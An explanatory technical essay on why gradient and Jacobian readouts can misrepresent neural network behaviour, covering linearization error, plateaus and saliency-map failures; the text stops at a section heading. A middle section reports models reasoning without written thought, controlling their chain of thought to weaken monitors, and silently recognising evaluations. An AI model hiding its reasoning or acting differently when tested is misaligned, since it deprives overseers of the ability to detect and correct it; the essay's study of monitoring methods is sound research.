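# When local gradient readouts misrepresent what a neural network will do

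## What a gradient readout is and what it is asked to tell us

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters, which its developers set by training it on data. People who study a trained network often want to know what it is doing with a particular input, such as which part of an image drove a classification or whether a chatbot is working towards something that its text leaves out. Some methods compute an answer from the network's first derivatives, which measure how fast its output would change if some number inside it changed very slightly. A gradient readout is any statement about a network's state or behaviour that comes from such a calculation.

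Gradient readouts are popular partly because they take little compute. The software that trains networks already computes derivatives. One backward pass through a network gives the slope of a chosen output with respect to every number the network computed along the way, whereas finding the same slopes by experiment would take a separate run for each number. But a derivative describes infinitesimal changes, and safety researchers usually want to know about large changes, reasoning that a model does not write down, and what the model will do later.

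### How a language model turns text into word scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a sequence of steps called layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for each token position. An activation is a vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands of them) that a person cannot interpret just by reading it.

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at each position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) compares the residual stream to a shared memory. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the identity of the token at its position, but by the last layer it holds what the model needs to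 predict the next token.

To make its prediction, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which has a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This multiplication, usually done after a rescaling step, gives each token a score called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits of 6 and 7, their probabilities would be about 27% and 73%.

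The unembedding translates the last activation into word scores. There is no comparable translation for a vector from the middle of the network, because half of the layers have yet to transform it. Derivatives relate a small change in that vector to the resulting change in the word scores, whatever the layers in between do.

### The gradient, the Jacobian and the first-order formula

Let h be an activation and f(h) be what the rest of the network computes from it, with the text and everything else fixed. Suppose first that f(h) is a single number, such as the logit of one word. The slope for one component of h is the change in f(h) divided by the change in that component, in the limit as the change in the component shrinks to zero. The gradient is the list of slopes for all components.

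A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and each logit has its own gradient. Stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian matrix, J(h). The h indicates that the matrix generally differs from one activation to another.

Now add a perturbation δ to the activation, where δ is a vector of changes, one for each component. The first-order formula estimates the new output:

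f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + J(h)δ

The right-hand side is the current output plus the sum of each change multiplied by its slope. Using it in place of the network is called linearization. The difference between the true effect and the predicted one is the remainder, which shrinks faster than δ when f is smooth.

A made-up network with a two-number activation shows the formula at work. Let the vocabulary be "tea" and "coffee", and let the remaining layers compute

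- logit of "tea" = h₁ × h₂
- logit of "coffee" = h₁² + h₂

Real layers are much larger, but they also contain products of activations, because a transformer's attention mechanism multiplies activations together. At h = (2, 3), the logits are 6 for "tea" and 7 for "coffee", so the network ranks "coffee" above "tea".

The slopes are easy to find. The "tea" logit changes at a rate of h₂ = 3 as h₁ moves, and at a rate of h₁ = 2 as h₂ moves. The rates for "coffee" are 2h₁ = 4 and 1. The Jacobian at this point therefore has the rows (3, 2) and (4, 1). Take a small perturbation, δ = (0.01, −0.02):

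- predicted change for "tea": 3 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.02 = −0.01
- predicted change for "coffee": 4 × 0.01 − 1 × 0.02 = +0.02

The formula therefore predicts logits of 5.99 and 7.02. Putting the new activation, (2.01, 2.98), through the network gives 5.9898 and 7.0201. The errors, 0.0002 and 0.0001, are tiny even compared with the small changes in the logits.

The same procedure works in a transformer, but changing the residual stream at one token position can affect the output at that position and every later one. It can't affect earlier positions because these models process text from left to right. Gurnee and colleagues therefore start with the Jacobian that links a middle-layer vector at one position to the final-layer vector at the same or a later position. Multiplying this Jacobian by the unembedding gives the first-order effect on the logits there. Their Jacobian lens averages such Jacobians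 over many texts and uses the result to translate middle-layer activations into words.

### Three questions that people put to a gradient

People use gradient readouts to answer at least three different questions, and much of the confusion about these methods comes from sliding between them.

1. **The nudge question.** How would the output respond to an infinitesimal change in the activation?
2. **The change question.** How would the output respond to a finite change, such as deleting a concept or swapping it for another?
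3. **The state question.** What is the network representing now, and what will it do if nobody interferes?

The Jacobian, by definition, gives the effect of a very small nudge to the activation at which it was computed. Training uses gradients in this local way. It computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to its parameters, takes a small step, and computes the gradient again, so no single gradient has to stay accurate for long. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, often take one gradient, or an average of many, and draw a conclusion from it about much more than a small step.

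#### Finite changes

To test whether a model's answer depended on some concept, a researcher would naturally ask what the model would have answered without it. Removing the concept moves the activation by a finite amount, and the exact effect of that move depends on the slopes all along the path from the starting point to the end point. The first-order formula uses only the slope at the start. Using it to estimate the effect therefore requires assuming that the slope stays roughly constant along the path, or at least that its average is close to its starting value.

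The tea-and-coffee network violates this assumption when the change is large. If we delete the first component by setting h₁ to zero, the formula predicts that "tea" will fall from 6 to 0 and "coffee" from 7 to −1, making "tea" the preferred word. "Tea" does fall to 0, but "coffee" falls only to 3 and stays ahead. The slope of "coffee" with respect to h₁ starts at 4 and declines steadily to 0 as h₁ falls, so the actual drop is half the predicted one. The Jacobian was correct at the starting point and predicted the small change almost perfectly.

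We can also answer the change question without the assumption by making the change and running the network. Gurnee and colleagues did this with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the Jacobian lens. They then replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction with an equally large one along the "Rugby" direction and let the computation continue, and the model output "Rugby". The two directions came from derivatives, but the evidence that the swap changes the answer came from the run and would have been just as good if the directions had come from somewhere else.

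#### Present contents and future behaviour

Using the derivative to answer the state question requires an additional premise that connects slopes to what the activation contains. If nobody interferes with the network, δ is zero, the first-order formula reduces to f(h) = f(h), and the Jacobian drops out. The slopes describe what would happen if the activation were changed.

The usual premise is that a network stores a concept along the direction in which pushing h would make the corresponding word more likely, and that a large component of h along this direction means the concept is present. This might be true of some concepts and false of others. Treating a missing word as evidence of a missing concept also requires assuming that every concept used in the computation has such a direction and that the readout includes it. This can fail in a saturated region, where the output is locally flat,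 so the slope is close to zero even though removing the concept entirely would change the answer.

Researchers often read contents from a Jacobian by multiplying it by the activation itself and ranking words by the result. This treats the whole activation as though it were a perturbation. In the toy network, the product ranks "tea" first, with 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 against 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11 for "coffee". The network's actual output ranks "coffee" first, 7 to 6. The rankings differ because the full linearization also contains a constant for each word (−6 for "tea" and −4 for "coffee"), which the product omits. This comparison is a little unfair to the Jacobian lens, which is meant to surface concepts that could appear in a model's output, including ones that are not about to appear. Still, the example shows that a score built from slopes is a different quantity from the output, and that its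 meaning has to be established separately.

Gurnee and colleagues told a model to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed words for arithmetic at early layers, then "nine", then "seven". Neither number was in the sentence. The readout showed the intermediate result and the final answer in the right order, which is good evidence that it captured part of the model's state in this case. The definition of a derivative did not guarantee this success, so how far it generalizes is an empirical question.

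Plain-language accounts can easily lose this distinction. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that when a pattern found with the lens becomes active, this does not necessarily mean that the model is saying the associated word, "just that the word is on its mind". That claim answers the state question. It may well be a fair interpretation of the experiments, but it does not follow from the Jacobian alone.

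Using a readout to predict future behaviour also assumes that a disposition visible in the current text will persist in later text. A language model writes one token, the token becomes part of its input, and the model computes new activations from the longer text. The Jacobian holds the text fixed, so it leaves out how a slight shift in one activation can change the next token and, through it, everything that follows. The assumption may be harmless for a short answer to a factual question. It is much riskier when predicting what an AI agent will do twenty steps into a task, after it has met files, web pages and error messages that nobody had seen when the readout was taken.

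### Why developers want to read activations

Developers have had an easier way to learn what their models are doing. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, which is a procedure and often a second model, can read this reasoning and flag cases for review or blocking. If a model writes out a plan to misbehave, the monitor can detect it without a Jacobian.

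OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that monitoring models through their written reasoning will become harder as they scale. It examines two abilities that would undermine this monitoring: reasoning without a written chain of thought, and controlling what the chain of thought contains. Models that are better at predicting text reason better without writing, and some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase its control over the written reasoning, as can training on text that other models generated. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

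Anthropic has changed its research plans for much the same reason. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. One motive is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop and deploy white-box monitors, which inspect activations directly. OpenAI seems to be less far along. A LessWrong post, *astra is hard to monitor*, says the company has no white-box technique in use to fall back on, though it is investing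 in several alternatives.

An audit that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 shows what such a monitor might catch. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than elsewhere. Their method trains one model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. It is not a gradient readout, because reading an activation this way does not use slopes of the audited model's output. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published two months later, uses derivatives to look for the same sort of unspoken content. An auditor who uses it to look for hidden test awareness is asking the state question,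 and needs the assumptions about directions and missing words to hold for that model and that concept.

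## How far a straight-line approximation can be trusted

If we know how sharply the function bends between the starting point and the end point, we can use calculus to bound the error of the first-order formula. For a large language model, the bending is hard to determine.

### The remainder bound

Take a single output, such as the logit of one word, and move the activation in a straight line from h to h + δ. Let M be the largest curvature along that path, meaning the fastest rate at which the slope changes per unit of distance. After a distance s, the slope in the direction of travel can differ from its starting value by at most M × s. The linearization uses the starting value all the way, so its error is at most the sum of these differences over the whole path. That sum is the area of a triangle whose base is the length of the perturbation, written ‖δ‖, and whose height is M‖δ‖:

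|error| ≤ (M/2)‖δ‖²

Suppose the slope is 1 and M is 0.5.

| Size of step | Predicted change | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

For the smallest step, the error is at most 5% of the prediction. For a step of 4, the error can be as large as the prediction. For example, the function f(x) = x − x²/4 has slope 1 at x = 0 and curvature of size 0.5 everywhere. It rises and then falls back to 0 at x = 4, so the true change is 0, but the formula predicts 4.

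The bound requires a value of M that holds along the whole path, which can't be determined from the curvature at the starting point alone. In small networks, researchers can sometimes estimate it. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) applies the same bound to weight changes during part of the training of a one-layer transformer. The worst-case error was 1–2% of typical logits of about 10,000, or 100 to 200, while the median margin on validation examples was about 800, so linearization is defensible in that case.

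With full-sized language models, researchers more often assume smoothness. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) scores the tokens in a chain of thought with gradients of the answer's log-probability. It gives remainder bounds for each layer, but describes the smoothness they need as a working assumption, because the method uses only first-order gradients. The gradient can be computed without knowing M, but the resulting prediction has no error bar. A certified radius, which is a proved limit on how far an input can move before the output changes, requires M or some substitute for it.

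### Kinks and linear pieces

The derivation also requires the slope to change gradually. Many networks contain ReLU units, which compute max(0, x). Their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, so no finite M bounds how fast it changes. At x = −0.1, a ReLU has slope 0 and curvature 0, so a linearization predicts that a step of 0.2 will leave the output at 0, but the output rises to 0.1 instead. Using the curvature at the starting point as M would give an error bound of zero.

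A network made only of ReLUs and matrix multiplications is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the same units are switched on, the Jacobian is constant and the first-order formula has no error. When a step crosses into another polytope, the error is only guaranteed to be at most 2L‖δ‖, provided no slope along the path is larger than L. This bound shrinks in proportion to the step size rather than its square, so halving the step may not reduce the relative error until the whole path fits inside one polytope.

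Transformers are not piecewise linear, because attention multiplies activations together. Many current ones also replace ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU and Swish. M exists for these models, but it can be so large that the bound, though valid, is too loose to be useful.

### Saturation and thresholds

Let f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). It rises with slope 1 until x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a linearization predicts that changing x will not affect the output, but moving x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. We can think of x as the number of clues pointing to an answer, where one clue is enough. With two clues, we can remove either one without changing the output, so the gradient is accurate for a small loss of evidence, even though the answer depends entirely on having some evidence.

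A straight-line approximation also fails near a threshold. Let the output be σ(10(a − 1)), where σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. With the factor of 10, nearly all of the climb happens close to a = 1. At a = 0 the slope is about 0.00045, so the approximation predicts that increasing a by 2 will raise the output by about 0.0009. The true increase is almost exactly 1. At a = 1 the slope is 2.5, so the approximation predicts an increase of 5 for the same step, which is impossible because the output can never exceed 1. The true increase is 0.5.

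This function is smooth, so the remainder bound applies. Its largest curvature is about 9.6, so for a step of 2 the bound allows an error of about 19, even though the output always lies between 0 and 1.

### Cancellation between paths

An activation in the residual stream affects the output by several routes. It reaches the end directly, because each layer adds to the stream without replacing it, and it also changes what later layers add. The gradient is the sum of the slopes along these routes, so it can be near zero when large slopes of opposite sign cancel.

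A simple example is f(x) = x − tanh(x). The first term is the direct path to the output, and the second is a later layer that cancels the signal by at most 1. At x = 0 the two terms have slopes of +1 and −1, which sum to 0, so the straight-line approximation predicts that a step of any size will have no effect. But moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.04, because the later layer removes only 0.96.

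Real language models contain something close to this. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families these vectors partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites). When they scaled one layer's contribution up or down, the next layer's opposition rose or fell with it. Many of the strongest components of the first layer's contribution had an eigenvalue near −1 in a symmetrized form of the next layer's Jacobian, which means that the next layer subtracts about one unit for every unit added. To first order, a push along such a direction vanishes one layer later. But the next layer begins to correct less effectively once the contribution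 is more than doubled, so a large enough push may not be fully cancelled even where the gradient is zero.

Near-cancellation between a direct and an indirect effect can also make the estimated total badly wrong when neither effect is badly approximated. Suppose a change has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the linearization puts the indirect effect at −9.99, an error of 11%, the estimated total is 0.01, which is a hundred times too small. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified this as a cause of false negatives in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. Researchers can measure the errors in these estimates by running the real intervention.

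### Attention and layer normalization

Kramár and colleagues traced another class of false negatives to saturated attention. At each token position, an attention head scores that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and sums information from those positions in proportion to the weights. If two positions have scores of 8 and 0, their weights are about 0.9997 and 0.0003, and the slope of the smaller weight with respect to its own score is also about 0.0003. If an intervention raises that score by 12, the first-order formula predicts that the weight will rise by 0.004. It actually rises by 0.98, so the head now takes nearly all its information from that position instead of the other.

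Kramár and colleagues fixed this by computing the new attention weights exactly and linearizing only the rest of the network. The correction requires less compute than two extra forward passes. It works because they knew which nonlinear component was causing the error, and it still relies on the gradient to approximate every later nonlinearity.

Layer normalization causes a different problem. Before a layer reads the residual stream, it rescales the vector to a standard size (some versions also subtract the mean). For example, rescaling the vector (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If an intervention first adds 12 to the third component, the length becomes 13 and the rescaled vector is about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The first two components are 62% smaller than before, although the intervention changed only the third. The first-order formula predicts no change in the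 first two, because the length of a vector has zero slope with respect to a component that starts at zero. It also predicts 2.4 for the third component instead of 0.92.

Normalization removes changes of scale, so multiplying the whole vector by ten leaves the normalized vector unchanged. At the last layer, only normalization and the unembedding remain, so the slope along the activation is zero. A readout that multiplies a Jacobian by the activation itself therefore gives zero there for every word in the vocabulary, however confident the model's prediction. The Jacobian lens avoids this because its Jacobian stops at the final-layer vector, before normalization. A related limit applies to very large additions. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports that in models that normalize the residual update, layers given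 a very long vector do little more than add a constant to it.

### Flat regions with sharp boundaries

All of these examples are possible in a network. Several experiments suggest that ordinary activations sit on plateaus, where small changes to an activation barely affect the output. The examples would matter little if the output instead changed at a steady rate over long distances.

In an early test, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*) ran GPT-2 small on ten-token snippets of web text. They rotated the residual-stream vector at the last position, early in the network, in random directions while keeping its length fixed. They measured the change in next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves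 the vector by 68% of its own length. This flat stretch did not appear when the starting vectors were artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution.

Heimersheim warned that the plateaus might have trivial explanations. A commenter argued that any model that behaves correctly on ordinary text, and so is not very sensitive to small variations in it, would produce a similar result. The cause hardly matters for a gradient readout, because the slope at the centre of a plateau is small regardless and contains no information about where the plateau ends.

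In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested how a model's output changes between two real activations. One pair of texts was "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model continues with "quiet", and the same text ending in "was in", which it continues with "a". They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for both texts and replaced it with 50 evenly spaced mixtures of the two. For each mixture, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final activation had moved. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. For a pair with similar meanings, a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the distance grew almost linearly. A gradient may therefore approximate fine distinctions reasonably well but the switch from one kind of continuation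 to another badly, though linear growth in distance is only weak evidence that the output itself moved in a straight line.

They repeated the walk for 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models had sharper jumps. Networks with random weights had almost none, and the jumps sharpened during training, so models learn the plateaus. The trend with size suggests that bigger models will be harder to linearize, though 7 billion parameters is small by current standards and the trend may not continue. The effect was smoother when they intervened at the seventh layer, and Gemma models were an exception.

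These stable regions are much larger than the polytopes of a piecewise linear network. Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign during a walk that appeared to cross one region boundary. The Jacobian therefore changes in detail at far more places than behaviour does, and an exact description of one polytope would cover only a tiny part of a region.

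#### Where the boundaries come from

In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that cause the plateaus. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block and an MLP block, which processes each token position separately. Freezing the MLP output removed the plateaus completely, while freezing the attention output made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalization had almost the same plateaus as the original. Neither softmax attention nor normalization seems to be the main cause here, although both can flatten a response, as the small examples above show.

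They also computed the Jacobians of the MLPs at each step of the walk. The Jacobian's norm, a measure of overall sensitivity, spiked at the boundary in layer after layer, and these sensitivities roughly multiply as the signal passes through the network. If each of 30 layers were 20% more sensitive at the boundary than elsewhere, the whole stack would be about 240 times as sensitive there. Consistent with this, plateaus were flatter and boundaries sharper when there were more layers between the intervention and the measurement.

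This compounding helps to reconcile the plateaus with evidence that seems to contradict them. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) report in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that linear models approximate single transformer layers well across several architectures and sizes, and that a layer's Jacobians at different reachable activations correlate strongly. They used these Jacobians to steer models successfully. Some of the similarity is built in, because each layer adds its output to its input, which contributes the same identity matrix to every Jacobian. But Patrawala and colleagues also found a nearly linear response when they scaled a layer's contribution anywhere between zero and double. A single layer can be close to linear over a useful range even when thirty in a row are not. Skifstad and colleagues' controller also measures the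 real activation at each layer and adjusts to it, so errors do not accumulate undetected, whereas a gradient taken once through the whole network has no such correction.

#### Directions and distances

If the Jacobian were constant, the size of the response would be the length of Jδ, and in any plane through the starting point, the perturbations that produce a response of a given size would form an ellipse. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured this shape in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. They rotated early activations towards directions that probably represent a concept, such as the average difference between "He ran home" and "She ran home" over many similar pairs, and towards mixtures of two such directions. They recorded the angle at which the later response passed a threshold, then fitted a curve with an exponent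 p, which is 2 for an ellipse.

The exponent p was about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for concept directions. At p = 2.3, a mixture of concept directions has to go further than an ellipse would allow before it leaves the plateau, by about 5% for an even mixture. This difference is small but consistent across models. In a toy network whose true feature directions were known, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the tested directions moved away from the true ones, so the exponent measured in real models may be an underestimate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take the result as a sign that networks suppress interference between concepts, but say the plateaus might have another origin.

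Finlayson and colleagues mapped larger stretches of activation space in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They drew a circle through one or two activations, sent every point on it through several layers, and measured how fast the output moved as the angle changed. Real activations lay in regions where the output moved slowly, separated by barriers where it moved fast. Synthetic activations with similar statistics often shared one slow region, with no barrier between them. The height of the barrier distinguished pairs of real activations from pairs of synthetic ones almost perfectly, with scores between 0.938 and 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Synthetic activations can also be assembled from the components of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a few recurring features. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations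 composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, that activations built this way lack the plateaus of real ones. A slope measured at an artificial activation is therefore a poor guide to the slope at a real one.

Crossing these boundaries can change a model's behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one slow region for compliance and another for refusal along the direction that separates the two. When they moved the activation of just the first response token into the refusal region, the model refused to answer "Why is the sky blue?" In another experiment, they steered English text towards Chinese, choosing the strength of each push so that the activation landed in the slow region on the far side. On text unlike the data used for tuning, 6.6% of tokens still came out non-Chinese, against 8.2% with the best fixed strength, which is a useful but modest gain. It came from taking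 derivatives at many points along a path, which revealed a boundary that the derivative at the starting point could not.

### Exact reconstruction and the detached Jacobian

Language models can appear linear when their computation is analyzed for one text at a time. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) replaced the computation for a given text with a set of matrices, one for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's input vector and adding the results reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The method worked on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

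Golden writes each operation as f(x) = A(x)x, where x is the input and A(x) is a matrix that depends on it. Normalization divides x by a scale that depends on x. Attention multiplies a linear function of x by weights that depend on x. The Swish function multiplies x by σ(x). Golden runs the model on a text, freezes every A(x) at the value it took, and uses software to compute the derivatives. Because the input-dependent parts are held constant, the result is the matrix A itself, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian.

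The true derivative has another term. By the product rule, in one dimension,

f′(x) = A(x) + A′(x)x

and the detached Jacobian leaves out the second part, the change in A. With Swish at x = −2, the frozen factor is σ(−2) ≈ 0.119, and 0.119 × (−2) gives the output, −0.238, exactly. The true slope is about −0.091. If x rises by 0.1, the output falls to −0.247, as the true slope predicts to three decimal places. The frozen factor predicts a rise to −0.226. It reproduces the output perfectly and gets the direction of the change wrong.

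In Golden's comparison, multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input gives a result far from the model's output, for the same reason that this product misranked "tea" and "coffee" in the toy network.

Golden says the matrices hold only at the input for which the software computed them, and would be "extremely different" a short distance away. An earlier version of the work was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, while the later one more accurately describes the models as pointwise linear. Golden also argues that whether the matrices hold at nearby points matters less for language models, since real inputs are always tokens from a fixed vocabulary and never points in between. That is fair if the goal is to describe one computation. But replacing one word with another makes a large change to the input and requires new matrices, and interventions on middle layers do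 use the points in between.

Exact reconstruction is also a weaker test than an error of 10⁻¹³ might suggest. For any nonzero input x and any output y, infinitely many matrices turn x into y. We can write down one of them, yxᵀ/‖x‖², without looking inside the network. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's weights. Their main patterns often translate into relevant words, and in a few pilot examples they could steer an unrelated sentence towards the Golden Gate Bridge. These results are the evidence that the matrices capture something meaningful, and the small reconstruction error adds little.

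*TensorLens* (2026) also represents an entire transformer as one linear map at a given input, and bounds the error of using that map at a nearby input. The bound is the size of the map times the size of the perturbation, plus the true change in the model's output. Any linear map that reproduces the original output satisfies this bound, by the triangle inequality. The bound includes the true change, so it is never smaller than the effect the map is supposed to predict.

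## What the failures of saliency maps showed

Researchers first tested gradient readouts extensively on image classifiers. A saliency map scores every pixel of an image, usually from a gradient, and displays the scores as a second image. The bright areas are supposed to mark what the network relied on. Between 2017 and 2022, these maps failed several tests. Some of the tests were themselves flawed, so the evidence is more mixed than the early papers suggest.

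### What the map computes and what people read into it

The plain gradient map computes the slope of the logit of one class, such as a species of bird, with respect to each pixel value. The slope measures how fast the logit changes when that pixel alone changes slightly.

Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value to give a first-order estimate of how far the logit would fall if that pixel were set to zero. Suppose a network computes the logit 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. The first pixel has the larger gradient (3 versus 0.5), but the second has the larger gradient-times-input (0.45 versus 0.3). Both rankings are correct because the network is linear. A small change to the first pixel has six times the effect of the same change to the second, but setting the second to zero lowers the logit more.

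A gradient-times-input map also depends on which colour the programmer stored as zero. If that colour is black, every black pixel scores zero, even when the network relies on that pixel being black. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two handwritten-digit classifiers that made identical predictions, but one took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps were the same, but their gradient-times-input maps differed.

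People usually read more into the picture than either calculation supports. A doctor who sees a bright patch on a scan is likely to conclude that the network diagnosed a tumour because of the patch and would have answered differently without it. But removing the patch would greatly change many pixels at once, and the slopes at the original image may not predict the effect.

### Randomizing the network

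If a saliency map explains a network, it should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They erased what Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer back. After each stage, they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained small networks to memorize the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy.

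The plain gradient map changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values as it backpropagates through the ReLUs, produced almost the same map however many layers had random weights. Its crisp maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

In gradient-times-input maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image itself. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but when the scores kept their signs, their correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. An analyst looking at the picture could easily mistake a randomized network's map for a trained network's.

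#### Replies to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images confounded the test. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, in which case similar maps would be correct. They built tasks in which the right map was known. In one, they placed two ImageNet photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group of classes. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both objects. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both showed this difference, so both methods passed. The evidence is a set of example images rather than a score over a dataset, but it shows that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned.

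Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that using the test to rank methods favors noisy maps, because it rewards maps for changing when the network's weights are randomized. They proved that, among maps whose expected covariance with the original map is not negative, those with zero covariance get the best expected score on a standard similarity measure. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass the test.

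The other problem is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, as the residual stream does in a transformer. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of such a network, its class scores were still clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should then stay similar too, but the test would penalize it for that.

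Binder and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backprop did better than the plain gradient on this test, though it had done worse on the randomization test. Several versions of relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the layers by fixed rules, also did better than the plain gradient. They still accept the randomization test as a yes-or-no check on whether a map depends on the weights at all. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that maps from methods that leave the backward pass unmodified do depend on the weights.

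The plain gradient is computed from the network's weights, so we learn little when it passes a test of whether saliency maps depend on those weights. Passing does not show whether the gradient predicts the effect of removing part of the input.

### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested whether two nearly identical images get similar maps. They took 512 ImageNet photos that a network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, a change that is hard to see. The predicted class stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000. The broad shape of the maps mostly survived this random noise, so the result weakens claims about particular pixels more than claims about regions. People can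 also deliberately make a map misleading without changing the network's answer.

As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, each map correctly showed the slopes at its own image, and the slopes differed between images. To first order, the gradient changes by the network's matrix of second derivatives multiplied by the change in the image, so the curvature that limits a linearization also makes the map unstable.

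A function's slope can change sharply while its output hardly changes. For example, let f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x). The sine term never shifts the output by more than 0.01, but it makes the slope, 1 + 2 cos(200x), vary between −1 and 3. The slope falls from 3 at x = 0 to −1 at x ≈ 0.016, while f rises by only 0.016. Over distances much longer than one period of the sine term, f rises at an average rate of about 1, which is far from the slope at either point.

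Readouts that test the network on altered inputs, instead of using gradients, can have this weakness too. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that adding slight noise to images of digits noticeably changed the explanations from every method tested. Two of the worst affected were occlusion, which covers parts of the image and reruns the network, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image.

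Ghorbani and colleagues suggested limiting how nonlinear a network can become during training. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, tried something similar by penalizing large gradients. Their image classifier's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.6%, but its gradient maps got better at identifying pixels the network didn't need. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the maps may have improved partly because the network became better at tolerating missing pixels.

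### Deleting pixels and retraining

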